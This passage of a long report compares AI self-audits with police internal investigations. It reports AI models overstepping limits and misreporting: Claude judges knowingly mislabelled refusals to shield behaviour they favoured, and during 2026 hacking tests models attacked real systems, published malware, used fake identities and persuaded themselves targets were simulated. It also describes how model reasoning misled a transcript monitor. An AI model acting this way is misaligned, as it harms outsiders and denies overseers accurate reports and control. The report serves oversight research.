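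Five Claude judges gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of attempts. Some acknowledged the refusal in their chain of thought, then labelled the transcript "compliant" to prevent training against behaviour they considered right. With the same transcripts and the same correct answer, the error rate for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74% to 3% when the prompt said instead that the "compliant" label would count against a transcript.

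Judge models from four other companies made such errors far less often, at rates between 1% and 14%. But Lynch and colleagues had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and other models might behave similarly when a label threatens something they value. The prompts also stated the consequences more plainly than usual.

A stricter definition of compliance cut the Claude judges' error rates to between 7% and 23%, but several then often refused to give a label. Giving the judges an explicit option to decline also helped under the original definition, though some still gave wrong labels in up to 27% of attempts. Leaving out the sentence about consequences lowered Claude Mythos Preview's error rate from 86% to 28%, which gives auditors a good reason not to tell the reviewer what will happen to the model under review.

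A written account can expose this kind of error. In a related test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a report that accurately described another model's refusal, then labelled the refusal compliant. The label alone would have misled readers, but they could have noticed the contradiction by comparing it with the report.

The experiments also show how two models can fail together without communicating. If one model sabotages a task because it objects to the task's purpose, a reviewer with the same objection may protect it. A reviewer from the same developer is an especially doubtful safeguard against this, because it may have learned the same values.

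### Model critics and human reviewers

Models can find faults that people miss. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques of code produced by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, but reported fewer false ones.

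More recent models compare well with expert reviewers of research. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that both an AI judge and former journal editors usually preferred the AI reviews without knowing who had written them.

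The evidence comparing human and AI reviewers is mixed. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 medical articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 cardiology manuscripts in which editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

An editor's preference for a review doesn't show how many of the paper's errors the review found. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured this by planting errors in real scientific papers and having a panel of models decide which ones each review had detected. For one astrophysics paper, a human also judged the reviews, without seeing the panel's decisions. Out of 132 cases, the human counted 31.1% as detections and the panel counted 34.8%. They disagreed in only five cases, and in each one the panel counted a detection that the human did not. Catch rates based on model graders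 may therefore be slightly too high.

Human reviewers can find weaknesses that a large panel of AI models misses. In a study submitted in December 2026, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). The eight reviews combined still missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. The panel's ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as those of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

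These figures measure how closely the models agreed with human reviewers, not whether the criticisms were correct. A weakness that a human reviewer identified may not have been real, and the main measure gave the models no credit for problems that only they raised. Human reviewers also often disagree, so another person might have left out many of the points that the models left out. But unless most of those points were unfounded, human review still catches problems that eight models together overlook.

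Reviewers seem to lose some of this variety when they read one another's work. In Wei and colleagues' study, models that read other models' reviews gave more similar ratings, but their ratings were no closer to those of human reviewers. The researchers also asked nine models to decide whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read human reviews. Some of that gap is to be expected, because the conferences had used the human reviews to make their decisions.

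Song describes a similar result from an earlier pilot, in which reviewers that could see previous conclusions merely confirmed them. The reasoning of the model under review can also mislead a reviewer. So a person and a model can catch different failures only if each examines the original evidence and records a verdict before seeing the other's.

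## A worked case: the cybersecurity test incidents of 2026

In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. Automated searches, Anthropic's researchers, monitoring models, outside investigators and the Claude models themselves have since reviewed these failures, so it is possible to compare how well each kind of review worked.

### What happened

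Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a piece of secret information, the "flag". An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises that went wrong. According to Anthropic's July report, a misunderstanding between the two companies had left an internet connection open, although the prompts said there was none. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

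Four models attacked systems that had nothing to do with the exercises, in runs lasting between about 10 and 34 hours:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
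- An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down on schedule. It went looking for the target and broke into an unrelated company's system.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by mistake and tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It then took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

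The Opus 4.6 break-in happened in January and the earliest of the others in April, but Anthropic found none of them until late July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally had automated reviewers check only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Its audits before release gave no warning either. None had used a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

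An outside review had also missed the January incident. In March, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It judged the risk of catastrophe to be very low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But it suspected that some misbehaviour had gone undetected. An early version of the model had by then broken into a real system, though during a test rather than in public use.

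### Searching the transcripts

Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached another company's systems. An AI agent searched the 141,006 runs, and by the next day Anthropic had identified three incidents that three months of ordinary sampling had missed.

Anthropic did not realise until August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, that this search had left out the set containing the January run. Having to assemble a complete record for the outside review therefore exposed the failure before the review began.

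Anthropic then ran its wider search. A simple scan picked out about 2% of 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude read those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding known failures is a useful test of a search, but four incidents are too few to establish a catch rate. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The earlier search had already caught three of them, so those three may have been easier to find than a typical incident.

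The searches started with a factual question, whether a model had reached the internet, which was easier to answer than what the model had done wrong. A network address in a transcript can show that the model reached the internet, even if the model's own output describes everything around it as simulated.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation

The July report accepted that the models had believed they were in a simulation, and called this belief arguably reasonable. The main evidence was the chain of thought, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as simulated. But the report noted that Mythos 5 had recognised early on that publishing its software on the real internet would be wrong, and had then persuaded itself that the internet was not real.

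In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said they were. It blamed the mistake on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. The new interpretation, that biased reasoning and recklessness had contributed, came from experiments and a closer reading of the transcripts.

In one experiment, the researchers showed the output of each command that Mythos 5 had run to a separate instance of the same model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it was evidence of a real system or a simulated one. The separate instances classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. During the incident itself, the model had clearly interpreted the output that way in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address the question in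 27%.

The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers asked the separate instances directly, while the original model had only volunteered its views. But even when the original model took a position, it called the evidence real less than 2% of the time. Some of the remaining gap may be reasonable, since the original model had read in its prompt that there was no internet access and the separate instances saw only the output. The same comparison for the research model, limited to the period when it was actively testing whether the internet was real, gave 66% against 31%.

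The researchers also edited what the model had seen and replayed the run from chosen points. In replays from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, it said that the system might be real about 11% of the time, which rose to 88% when the researchers added stronger signs of a real system. It went ahead about 45% of the time either way. If it had gone ahead because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often.

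When the model was told directly that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, it never published the software by its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own work came in between. Anthropic suspects that the model's momentum also affected how it interpreted new evidence. If so, a review in the same context would be less reliable, as it was for shorter tasks in the experiments on self-attribution bias.

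The replays also weakened an encouraging finding in the July report. The research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, and Anthropic had cautiously taken this as a sign that more advanced models behave better. But when the researchers replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of attempts. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about a two-in-three chance of stopping within 200 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is more likely.

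Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise organisers had arranged for the company to take part. More evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer instruction from the operator cut it to zero. An auditor who blamed all the incidents on confusion about simulations would have recommended the wrong remedy for this one.

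### Questioning the models

The researchers interviewed the models by cutting a transcript off at a chosen point and adding a question. Mythos 5's answers depended heavily on when they asked. Shortly after it had settled on its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in as many as 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by its 250th action and to near zero when it published the software more than a thousand actions later, although the evidence of a real system had grown in the meantime.

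Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers presented the question as a private note that its operators would not read, in 27% of answers compared with 13% normally. Anthropic does not consider the effect large, but it suggests that the model sometimes held back a concern that an auditor would want to hear.

Some answers contradicted each other. When Mythos 5 conceded a small chance of doing real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, it withdrew the concession and claimed to be certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In 75% of answers, Opus 4.7 initially said it had authorisation. When the researchers asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it did not.

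An admission can also be weak evidence of bias when a leading question prompted it. The researchers told the research model that it had explained away signs of a real system and asked whether this was biased. It conceded at least some bias every time, but a model that agreed with every accusation would do the same.

When nine models answered a question about bias in the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 admitted the bias least often, about 23% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 admitted it nearly every time. This is more encouraging, and they might be better reviewers of Mythos 5's work than Mythos 5 is. But the same caution applies, since the transcript did not include their own work. Anthropic warns that their answers may not predict how they would respond to questions about their own actions.

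### A monitor misled by the model's reasoning

Anthropic also ran its monitoring systems on the transcripts to see whether they would have caught the incidents. In one system, which reads transcripts after the fact, Claude Opus 4.8 flags suspicious actions and a second stage filters the flags. Another, the screening model from Anthropic's coding agent, does not see the agent's reasoning. The table shows the share of actions each would have flagged or blocked.

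| Reviewer | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript monitor, with reasoning | About 1% | About 50% | Incident flagged |
| Transcript monitor, without reasoning | About 50% | Not reported | No actions flagged |
| Coding agent's screening model | 66% | 55% | 7% |

The transcript monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most serious of those Anthropic examined in depth. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the targets as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the model's actions as permissible. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the same actions from the commands and their results alone.

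Removing the reasoning would not work in every case, however. The monitor caught the research model only because the model's reasoning identified the harm. It was hard to tell from the rest of the transcript that anything had gone wrong. An auditor could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate any case that either version flags, but this would produce more false alarms. Anthropic does not give a false alarm rate for the version without reasoning, so it is unclear how many more there would be.

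Using a more suspicious monitor would not work well in these tests. The filters that block hacking requests in Anthropic's public models flagged more than 40% of the actions in each incident, but many of the flagged actions came before the model had reached the internet. The filters flagged those actions because they were hacking, which was the assigned task. Anthropic has since built monitors that block attempts to escape a test environment, and it reports that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. It designed them after learning of the incidents, so this is a weaker test than catching a failure nobody had anticipated.

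Human error can also make a monitor less effective. In a separate review of the tasks used to train its models, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid automated flags as false positives, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. Some of these flawed tasks rewarded cheating, and the company suspects this kind of flaw contributed to the incidents.

### METR's terms of access

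Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR gets wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but under the agreement as described, both organisations must agree to any extension.

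In July, METR had already published an outline of the questions that outside investigators should answer after a model misbehaves and the access they might need. According to The Decoder, investigators should be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They should also try to trace the misbehaviour to the training that caused it and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

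The published terms cover transcripts and interviews, and Anthropic also mentioned in its July report that METR could run the relevant models. The terms do not specifically include access to training data, although the list may be incomplete. METR appears not to have published its findings by early December 2026, so whether it agrees with Anthropic's September account is not yet known.

### Two reviews of the British incident

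The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. Unlike Anthropic, it had deliberately switched on internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. This evidence came from network traffic, which does not depend on a model's account of itself.

AISI then reviewed 122 runs of the exercise. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The project did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence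 of real-world harm.

Anthropic and AISI analysed the transcripts and published their results together in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations. Anthropic called this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI concluded that Mythos 5 had probably engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning that favours a convenient conclusion over the evidence.

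*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes AISI's experiments. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full transcript with a summary to fit within the context window. The researchers edited one of these summaries to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. All the model's further actions took place in a simulation.

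After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample after 16 edits. A review that relied on the model's answers about its situation would have wrongly predicted that it would not attack. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

Most other models also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Six of the seven models tested did this, including two from OpenAI. The wording of the question mattered too. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

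AISI's case for motivated reasoning is based partly on the direction of Mythos 5's errors. The model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One might expect careless reasoning to produce errors in both directions. But a model that expects hacking exercises to be simulated could make one-sided mistakes without any motive, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that motives are difficult to analyse.

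### Where the two organisations disagree

AISI and Anthropic each built simulated hacking exercises to measure how common the behaviour is. AISI counted runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic counted runs with any severely harmful action, including the use of a fake identity. The table shows the results for the models that both tested.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
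|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Anthropic's newer models looked worse on its own test than on AISI's. Anthropic's test used a broader definition, and its automated examiner tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the difference does not show that AISI was lenient. But it is evidence that a company will not always choose the test that makes its products look safest.

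XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on why the newer models behaved better. Anthropic credits improved training. AISI points out that the newer models were much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. If the newer models held back because they recognised the test, their low rates of misbehaviour might not carry over to real work.

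Anthropic has evidence for its explanation from an experiment that an outsider could not easily have run. It continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more exercises that reward a model for respecting limits. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. But the scores came from simulated tests, so they do not rule out AISI's explanation.

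### What insiders and outsiders could each see

Anthropic could examine how it had trained the model, while AISI lacked information about training and could offer only indirect evidence about causes. Anthropic disclosed that it had made two versions of Mythos 5, one with early forms of a few such exercises and one without, and had released the second. Employees found that version more usable, and its slightly worse results on alignment tests fell within the variation Anthropic had seen before. The company now considers the choice a mistake.

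Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internal activity, using a tool that translates it into text. They applied the tool to 234 actions in which Mythos 5 had called its environment simulated. In 44 of them, the tool's output suggested that the environment was real. The tool can invent details, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model had unexpressed doubts.

AISI's main contribution was to compare models from different companies. Anthropic's published comparisons cover only Claude models, so on their own they could not show whether the problem was unique to Anthropic. AISI had access to the full chain of thought of every model it studied and could run each one without its hacking filters. It also turned the incident into a test for other developers' new models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that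 the OpenAI model, tested before its release, attacked more often than two of its predecessors. The model usually stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret.

Anthropic raised the possibility of motivated reasoning in August and set out its revised account in September, before AISI reported, so AISI's findings did not cause it to withdraw its July interpretation. The two organisations discussed their findings while investigating the British incident, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than two independent verdicts would have been.

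AISI was independent of Anthropic, but it had designed the test it was reporting on. It acknowledged that its design choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour, but its October report concentrates on the models. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the common failure in the incidents at AISI and the AI companies was that nobody was monitoring the tests. AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for outside review.

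Outside reviewers also depend on developers for access. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released the model in September without first giving it to AISI, which it had not done before. AISI's October report includes results for Mythos 5.1, but the model was already in use by then.

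## How often police forces and agencies clear their own staff

Anthropic and AISI each investigated a failure in which they had a stake. Police forces do this routinely, and many publish the results. In most forces, an internal affairs unit made up mainly of the force's own officers investigates.

### From complaint to finding

The *Internal Affairs Survey Report* (Harris and Perry, 2022) surveyed internal affairs units in large US city police departments and received at least partial answers from 213 of 436. The average unit had 3.6 full-time investigators, who usually worked under a lieutenant or captain.

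Most cases start with a complaint. About half of the departments let any employee accept one, but more than a third allow only certain officers, mostly supervisors, to do so. About a quarter require the complainant to sign a legal document, such as a sworn statement, and almost a third of complaint forms mention a penalty for false complaints. Three-quarters of departments can settle some complaints informally at this stage, for example by explaining to the complainant that the officer acted lawfully.

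In most departments, a supervisor then classifies the complaint, often by seriousness, and an investigator gathers evidence. In one large US city, the investigator gives the officer a written statement of the allegation, interviews them, and can also require a lie detector test, a medical examination or financial records (Mikdash, 2023, *The Impact of Internal Oversight on Arrest and Use of Force*).

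The investigator's report goes up the chain of command. About 63% of the units that Harris and Perry surveyed recommend a finding, such as sustained or unfounded, but only 16% recommend a penalty. The chief of police usually makes the final decision on both. Officers can appeal the finding in 84% of departments, and complainants can in 38%. In more than half of the departments that let officers appeal, the chief or a deputy hears the appeal, so the same office may decide a case twice.

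*In 150 shootings, the FBI deemed its agents faultless* (2013), a New York Times investigation reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, describes the FBI's separate procedure for shootings by its agents. A team from the bureau's Inspection Division interviews witnesses, studies the physical evidence and writes a narrative of what happened. A panel of senior FBI officials reads the narrative and supporting documents, decides whether the shooting complied with policy, and recommends any discipline. The team's report does not usually mention earlier shootings by the same agent.

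### The rates and what they count

*Is It an Inside Job?* (Liederbach, Boyd and colleagues, 2007) examined the complaint files of a Midwestern police department that had sustained 3 of 180 citizen complaints.

The FBI's record is similar. From 1993 to early 2011, its agents shot about 150 people, killing about 70, and the bureau judged all of these shootings justified. Its records covered 289 deliberate shootings, many of which wounded nobody. It faulted five, none of which hit anyone with a bullet. Savage (2016), one of the reporters on the investigation, later noted one exception, a 2012 shooting in Queens, New York.

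*No Action Taken* (Martínez, Cantor and Ewing, 2014) uses records of 809 complaints of abuse by US Border Patrol agents. Customs and Border Protection, the patrol's parent agency, had decided 485 of them, and 472 of those decisions (97%) were "No Action Taken". *Still No Action Taken* (Cantor and Ewing, 2017) reports the same outcome in 95.9% of 1,255 later cases. This outcome describes the agency's response, so it does not necessarily mean that the agency thought the allegation was false.

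More recent figures come from the Los Angeles Police Department's *2024 Summary of Complaints* and the Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory Board's *Civilian Complaints* (2026), a draft report covering 521 California agencies. The table shows the exoneration rate for each group of cases, which for the Border Patrol includes "no action" outcomes.

| Agency and period | Cases counted | Number | Exoneration rate |
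|---|---|---|---|
| Midwestern police department | Citizen complaints | 180 | 98.3% |
| FBI, 1993 to early 2011 | Deliberate shootings | 289 | 98.3% |
| Border Patrol, 2012 to 2015 | Complaints with a recorded outcome | 1,255 | 95.9% |
| Los Angeles police, 2024 | Complaints from the public | 3,942 | 96.4% |
| Los Angeles police, 2024 | Complaints from the department itself | 323 | 23.2% |
| California agencies, 2025 | Civilian complaints decided | 13,038 | 90.8% |

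A rate can change considerably depending on which cases are counted. The 97% "no action" share in the earlier Border Patrol data excludes 324 complaints that were still pending. Including them would reduce the share to 58%, although many of them might also have ended in no action. The data also covered only complaints that a government inspector general had declined to investigate. If the inspector general kept the strongest cases, the remaining complaints would have been weaker than average.

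In Harris and Perry's survey, 112 departments sustained an average of 32% of citizen complaints in 2019, about nine times the Los Angeles rate for complaints from the public. This average counts every department equally, whether it received one complaint or 1,852. Departments also differ in what they record as a complaint. Some may leave out minor complaints that they settle informally, which would raise the share they sustain.

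California has no uniform definition of a civilian complaint. The share of cases there that ended as "exonerated", in the narrow sense that no rule was broken, fell from 39.5% in 2023 to 17% in 2024. A cyberattack prevented Oakland's police, who receive an unusually large number of complaints, from reporting theirs for 2024 in time, which may explain part of the drop.

### Why a high rate does not prove a whitewash

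When failures are rare, a good reviewer and a poor one can clear staff at similar rates, as the earlier example of two reviewers showed. The FBI's defenders argue that bad shootings are rare because its agents are older and better trained than city police and mostly take part in planned operations. Some complaints are also false or about lawful conduct.

Outside bodies sometimes clear officers at similar rates. San Francisco's outside complaints agency sustained 79 of 2,012 allegations (3.9%) in 2025, according to the city. California's police licensing body reviewed closed cases and found little disagreement with agencies' decisions not to sustain allegations, according to *POST's 2025 Decertification Report* (2026), a summary by the police officers' association LAAPOA. That review is weaker evidence if the licensing body relied mainly on the agencies' own files.

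Another common explanation, that many complaints come down to one person's word against another's, would account for only a small part of the Los Angeles rate. Of the allegations the department did not sustain in 2024, it closed 5.6% for insufficient evidence and classified 72% as unfounded or "demonstrably false", meaning it claimed to know they were untrue.

Some of those conclusions are hard to accept without seeing the evidence. The department sustained none of 1,766 allegations of biased policing and classified 86% of them as unfounded or demonstrably false. Video can prove that an officer never made an alleged remark, but it often can't show why the officer stopped one driver and not another.

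The department sustained 77% of the complaints it brought itself, compared with 3.6% of those from the public. This may be because it tends to bring a complaint when it already has good evidence. For example, it sustained 19 of 21 allegations of driving while impaired, which a breath or blood test can establish, but only 11 of 923 allegations of unauthorised force. Greater trust in insiders seems a less likely explanation, because the department sustained only 6.6% of complaints from individual employees.

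### How a wrong clearance happens

In 2002, an FBI agent looking for a bank robber shot Joseph Schultz, an innocent 20-year-old, in the jaw during a traffic stop. The agent said Schultz had reached toward his waist. Schultz said he reached for the car door because another agent was shouting at him to open it. The FBI left Schultz's statement out of its narrative and did not mention that the movement was in dispute.

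A full page of the narrative described a chase that made Schultz seem dangerous, saying his car "rapidly accelerated" after the agents turned on their siren. A county detective pointed out that the car was in a merge lane and had to speed up to join traffic. An expert hired for Schultz's lawsuit estimated its top speed at 12 miles per hour. One member of the FBI panel saw no imminent danger in the account, but the others voted that the shooting was justified. The FBI later paid Schultz $1.3 million. A grand jury declined to indict the agent, so the case does not prove that he committed a crime, but the panel judged him on an incomplete record.

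In other cases, a later official review reversed the decision. The FBI cleared a sniper who had killed a woman during a 1992 standoff at Ruby Ridge, Idaho, but the Justice Department later judged the shot improper. The Los Angeles Times article *California police uphold few complaints of officer misconduct and investigations stay secret* (2018) describes how a sheriff's department conducted a preliminary investigation into a woman's complaint about her arrest and rejected it. Years later, after a judge had exonerated her, the department investigated again and fired the deputy for lying about the arrest.

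An independent investigation can also support the internal account. When FBI agents killed a prayer leader, Luqman Ameen Abdullah, in a 2009 raid near Detroit, critics suspected that the agents had planted the gun beside him. The state attorney general's office found that bullet fragments in an FBI dog matched the handgun and not the agents' rifles, which supported the agents' claim that Abdullah had shot the dog.

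### Testing whether cleared complaints were true

These cases show that internal reviews sometimes miss misconduct, but not how often. Reinvestigating thousands of old complaints would be difficult, so *Good Cop, Bad Cop* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2018) tested whether complaints predicted later trouble. It used about 50,000 civilian allegations against Chicago police officers, only 2.4% of which investigators had sustained. If the rest were mostly baseless, past complaints against an officer should barely predict that officer's future conduct.

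An officer in a busy, high-crime district may receive more complaints without behaving worse. The researchers therefore compared each officer with others in the same district and half-year, and also adjusted for age and experience. They then reduced each officer's score to allow for chance:

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{\nu} \times R$$

Here $\bar{\nu}$ is the average number of complaints per half-year above or below what the comparison predicts, and *R* is the estimated share of that difference that reflects the officer rather than luck. An officer who averaged 0.5 extra complaints, with an *R* of 0.6, would score 0.3.

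The researchers compared officers' scores, based on complaints made between 2002 and 2008, with civil rights lawsuits from 2009 to 2014. Among the 80% of officers with the lowest scores, complaints did not predict lawsuits. The 1% with the highest scores, about 120 officers, led to almost five times the usual number of payouts. Jason Van Dyke, who killed Laquan McDonald in 2014, was in the highest-scoring 3% before the shooting.

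Hard work is unlikely to explain why some officers attract both more complaints and more lawsuits. The worst 1% also received about four times as many allegations about off-duty behaviour, such as drunk driving and domestic violence. When officers moved to a new district, their complaints there closely matched what their records elsewhere predicted. Lawyers also probably did not use the complaint records to choose whom to sue, because the records did not become public until late 2015.

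The complaints that investigators had not sustained must therefore have contained real information about misconduct. But the study does not show which complaints were true, so it cannot be used to calculate how much misconduct investigators caught. Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure, because a city may settle a weak case to avoid a trial. For part of the period, a civilian agency outside the police department received the complaints and investigated many of them, so the study is not purely a test of police investigating themselves. Investigators also needed "clear and convincing" evidence to sustain a complaint, a higher standard than the balance of the evidence, so even an impartial investigator would have had to clear some guilty officers.

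Chicago dropped about 55% of allegations because the complainant had not signed an affidavit. If this requirement mainly removed false complaints, unsigned complaints should have predicted lawsuits less well than signed ones. The researchers also tested this, using a shorter period for which the reason for closing cases was on record, and found that signed and unsigned complaints predicted lawsuits about equally well.

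Complainants often drop out. In the Midwestern department, 27% of the citizen complaints that investigators did not sustain came from people who had withdrawn, could not be found or had stopped responding. Even without those cases, the department would have sustained only about 2.3% of the remaining complaints.

Ba, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *Management of Police Misconduct Investigations*, looked for faults in the investigations themselves. They analysed more than 25,000 allegations in New York, Chicago and Philadelphia and read over 9,000 unpublished accounts of investigations in Philadelphia. Many investigations there ended because the complainant missed a step in a long process. Of the complaints that Philadelphia's public data classed as "departmental violations", 36% were in fact serious charges, such as theft, improper searches or mishandling evidence. Serious discipline was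 very rare in all three cities, even when investigators confirmed the misconduct.

Reading the files can show that an investigation stopped before anyone had established the facts, or that a vague label hid a serious charge, but not how many of the abandoned complaints were true. The paper is an unfinished draft, so its figures may change. Ba and colleagues also argue that people who consider the system a sham will stop reporting misconduct, which would remove real failures from the data.

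### Whether investigations change behaviour

Mikdash asked whether being investigated changes how officers behave. In the unnamed city she studied, dispatchers send the nearest available officer to an emergency call, so officers cannot avoid difficult calls after a complaint. She compared each officer's calls shortly before and after a complaint, and separately compared investigated officers with others.

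Neither comparison showed a change in how often officers made arrests or used force, even after a suspension. The results rule out a fall of more than 25% in the use of force, but a smaller one is possible. Only 1% of the sustained allegations concerned excessive force, so the discipline may have given officers little reason to use less force.

The study does not measure how many failures investigators missed. Officers might not change their behaviour after accurate findings, and fear might make them behave better even after inaccurate ones. *Does Discipline Decrease Police Misconduct?* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2023) reached a different conclusion in Chicago, where a sustained allegation reduced the officer's later misconduct. It measured misconduct by later complaints that investigators did not sustain, whereas Mikdash measured arrests and force, so both results could be right.

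### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI self-audit shares some weaknesses with an internal police investigation. The reviewer may hold the same mistaken beliefs as whoever made the decision. An FBI official who accepts the bureau's view of a high-risk stop may find a shooting reasonable for the same reasons the agent did. The organisation also has an interest in the outcome, because a finding of fault may expose a police department to lawsuits and a loss of public trust, or an AI company to regulation and a loss of customers.

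The two cases are most alike in that the side under review shaped the record. The FBI panel relied on a narrative that left out Schultz's side, and Anthropic's transcript monitor relied partly on Mythos 5's repeated description of its targets as simulated. Either reviewer might have reached a different conclusion with more of the evidence or less of the agent's interpretation.

Other causes of police leniency do not apply to a model, which has no career to protect and no colleagues who might shun it for reporting them. Models are still often lenient toward their own work, and Claude models acting as judges have knowingly mislabelled transcripts to protect behaviour they considered right. Because the causes differ, police exoneration rates can't be used to predict how often a model will clear itself.

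An officer who is reprimanded after an investigation may behave better, but a model will not normally behave differently in later conversations unless the developer changes its training, instructions or tools. Mikdash's findings about deterrence therefore have little relevance to AI.

A police investigation usually depends on someone complaining and continuing to cooperate, whereas an AI company can search every transcript it has kept. The search can still miss harm that does not appear in the transcripts. For example, a person harmed by a model's advice may be the only one who knows about it.

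The Chicago study found that serious misconduct was concentrated among a few officers. Copies of an AI model share the same weights, so their failures are more likely to cluster around particular tasks or instructions than in particular copies. An auditor looking for patterns in cleared cases should therefore group them by situation rather than by copy.

The main advantage of an AI audit is that investigators can rerun the decision. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident many times with different evidence, which nobody could do with the Schultz traffic stop. An auditor can also plant known failures to measure how often a model catches them. Police forces rarely run similar tests. Only 5 of 144 departments in Harris and Perry's survey sent undercover officers to pose as complainants, and that mainly tests whether a department accepts complaints properly, not whether its investigators reach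 the right findings.

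## Whether outside reviewers reach different findings

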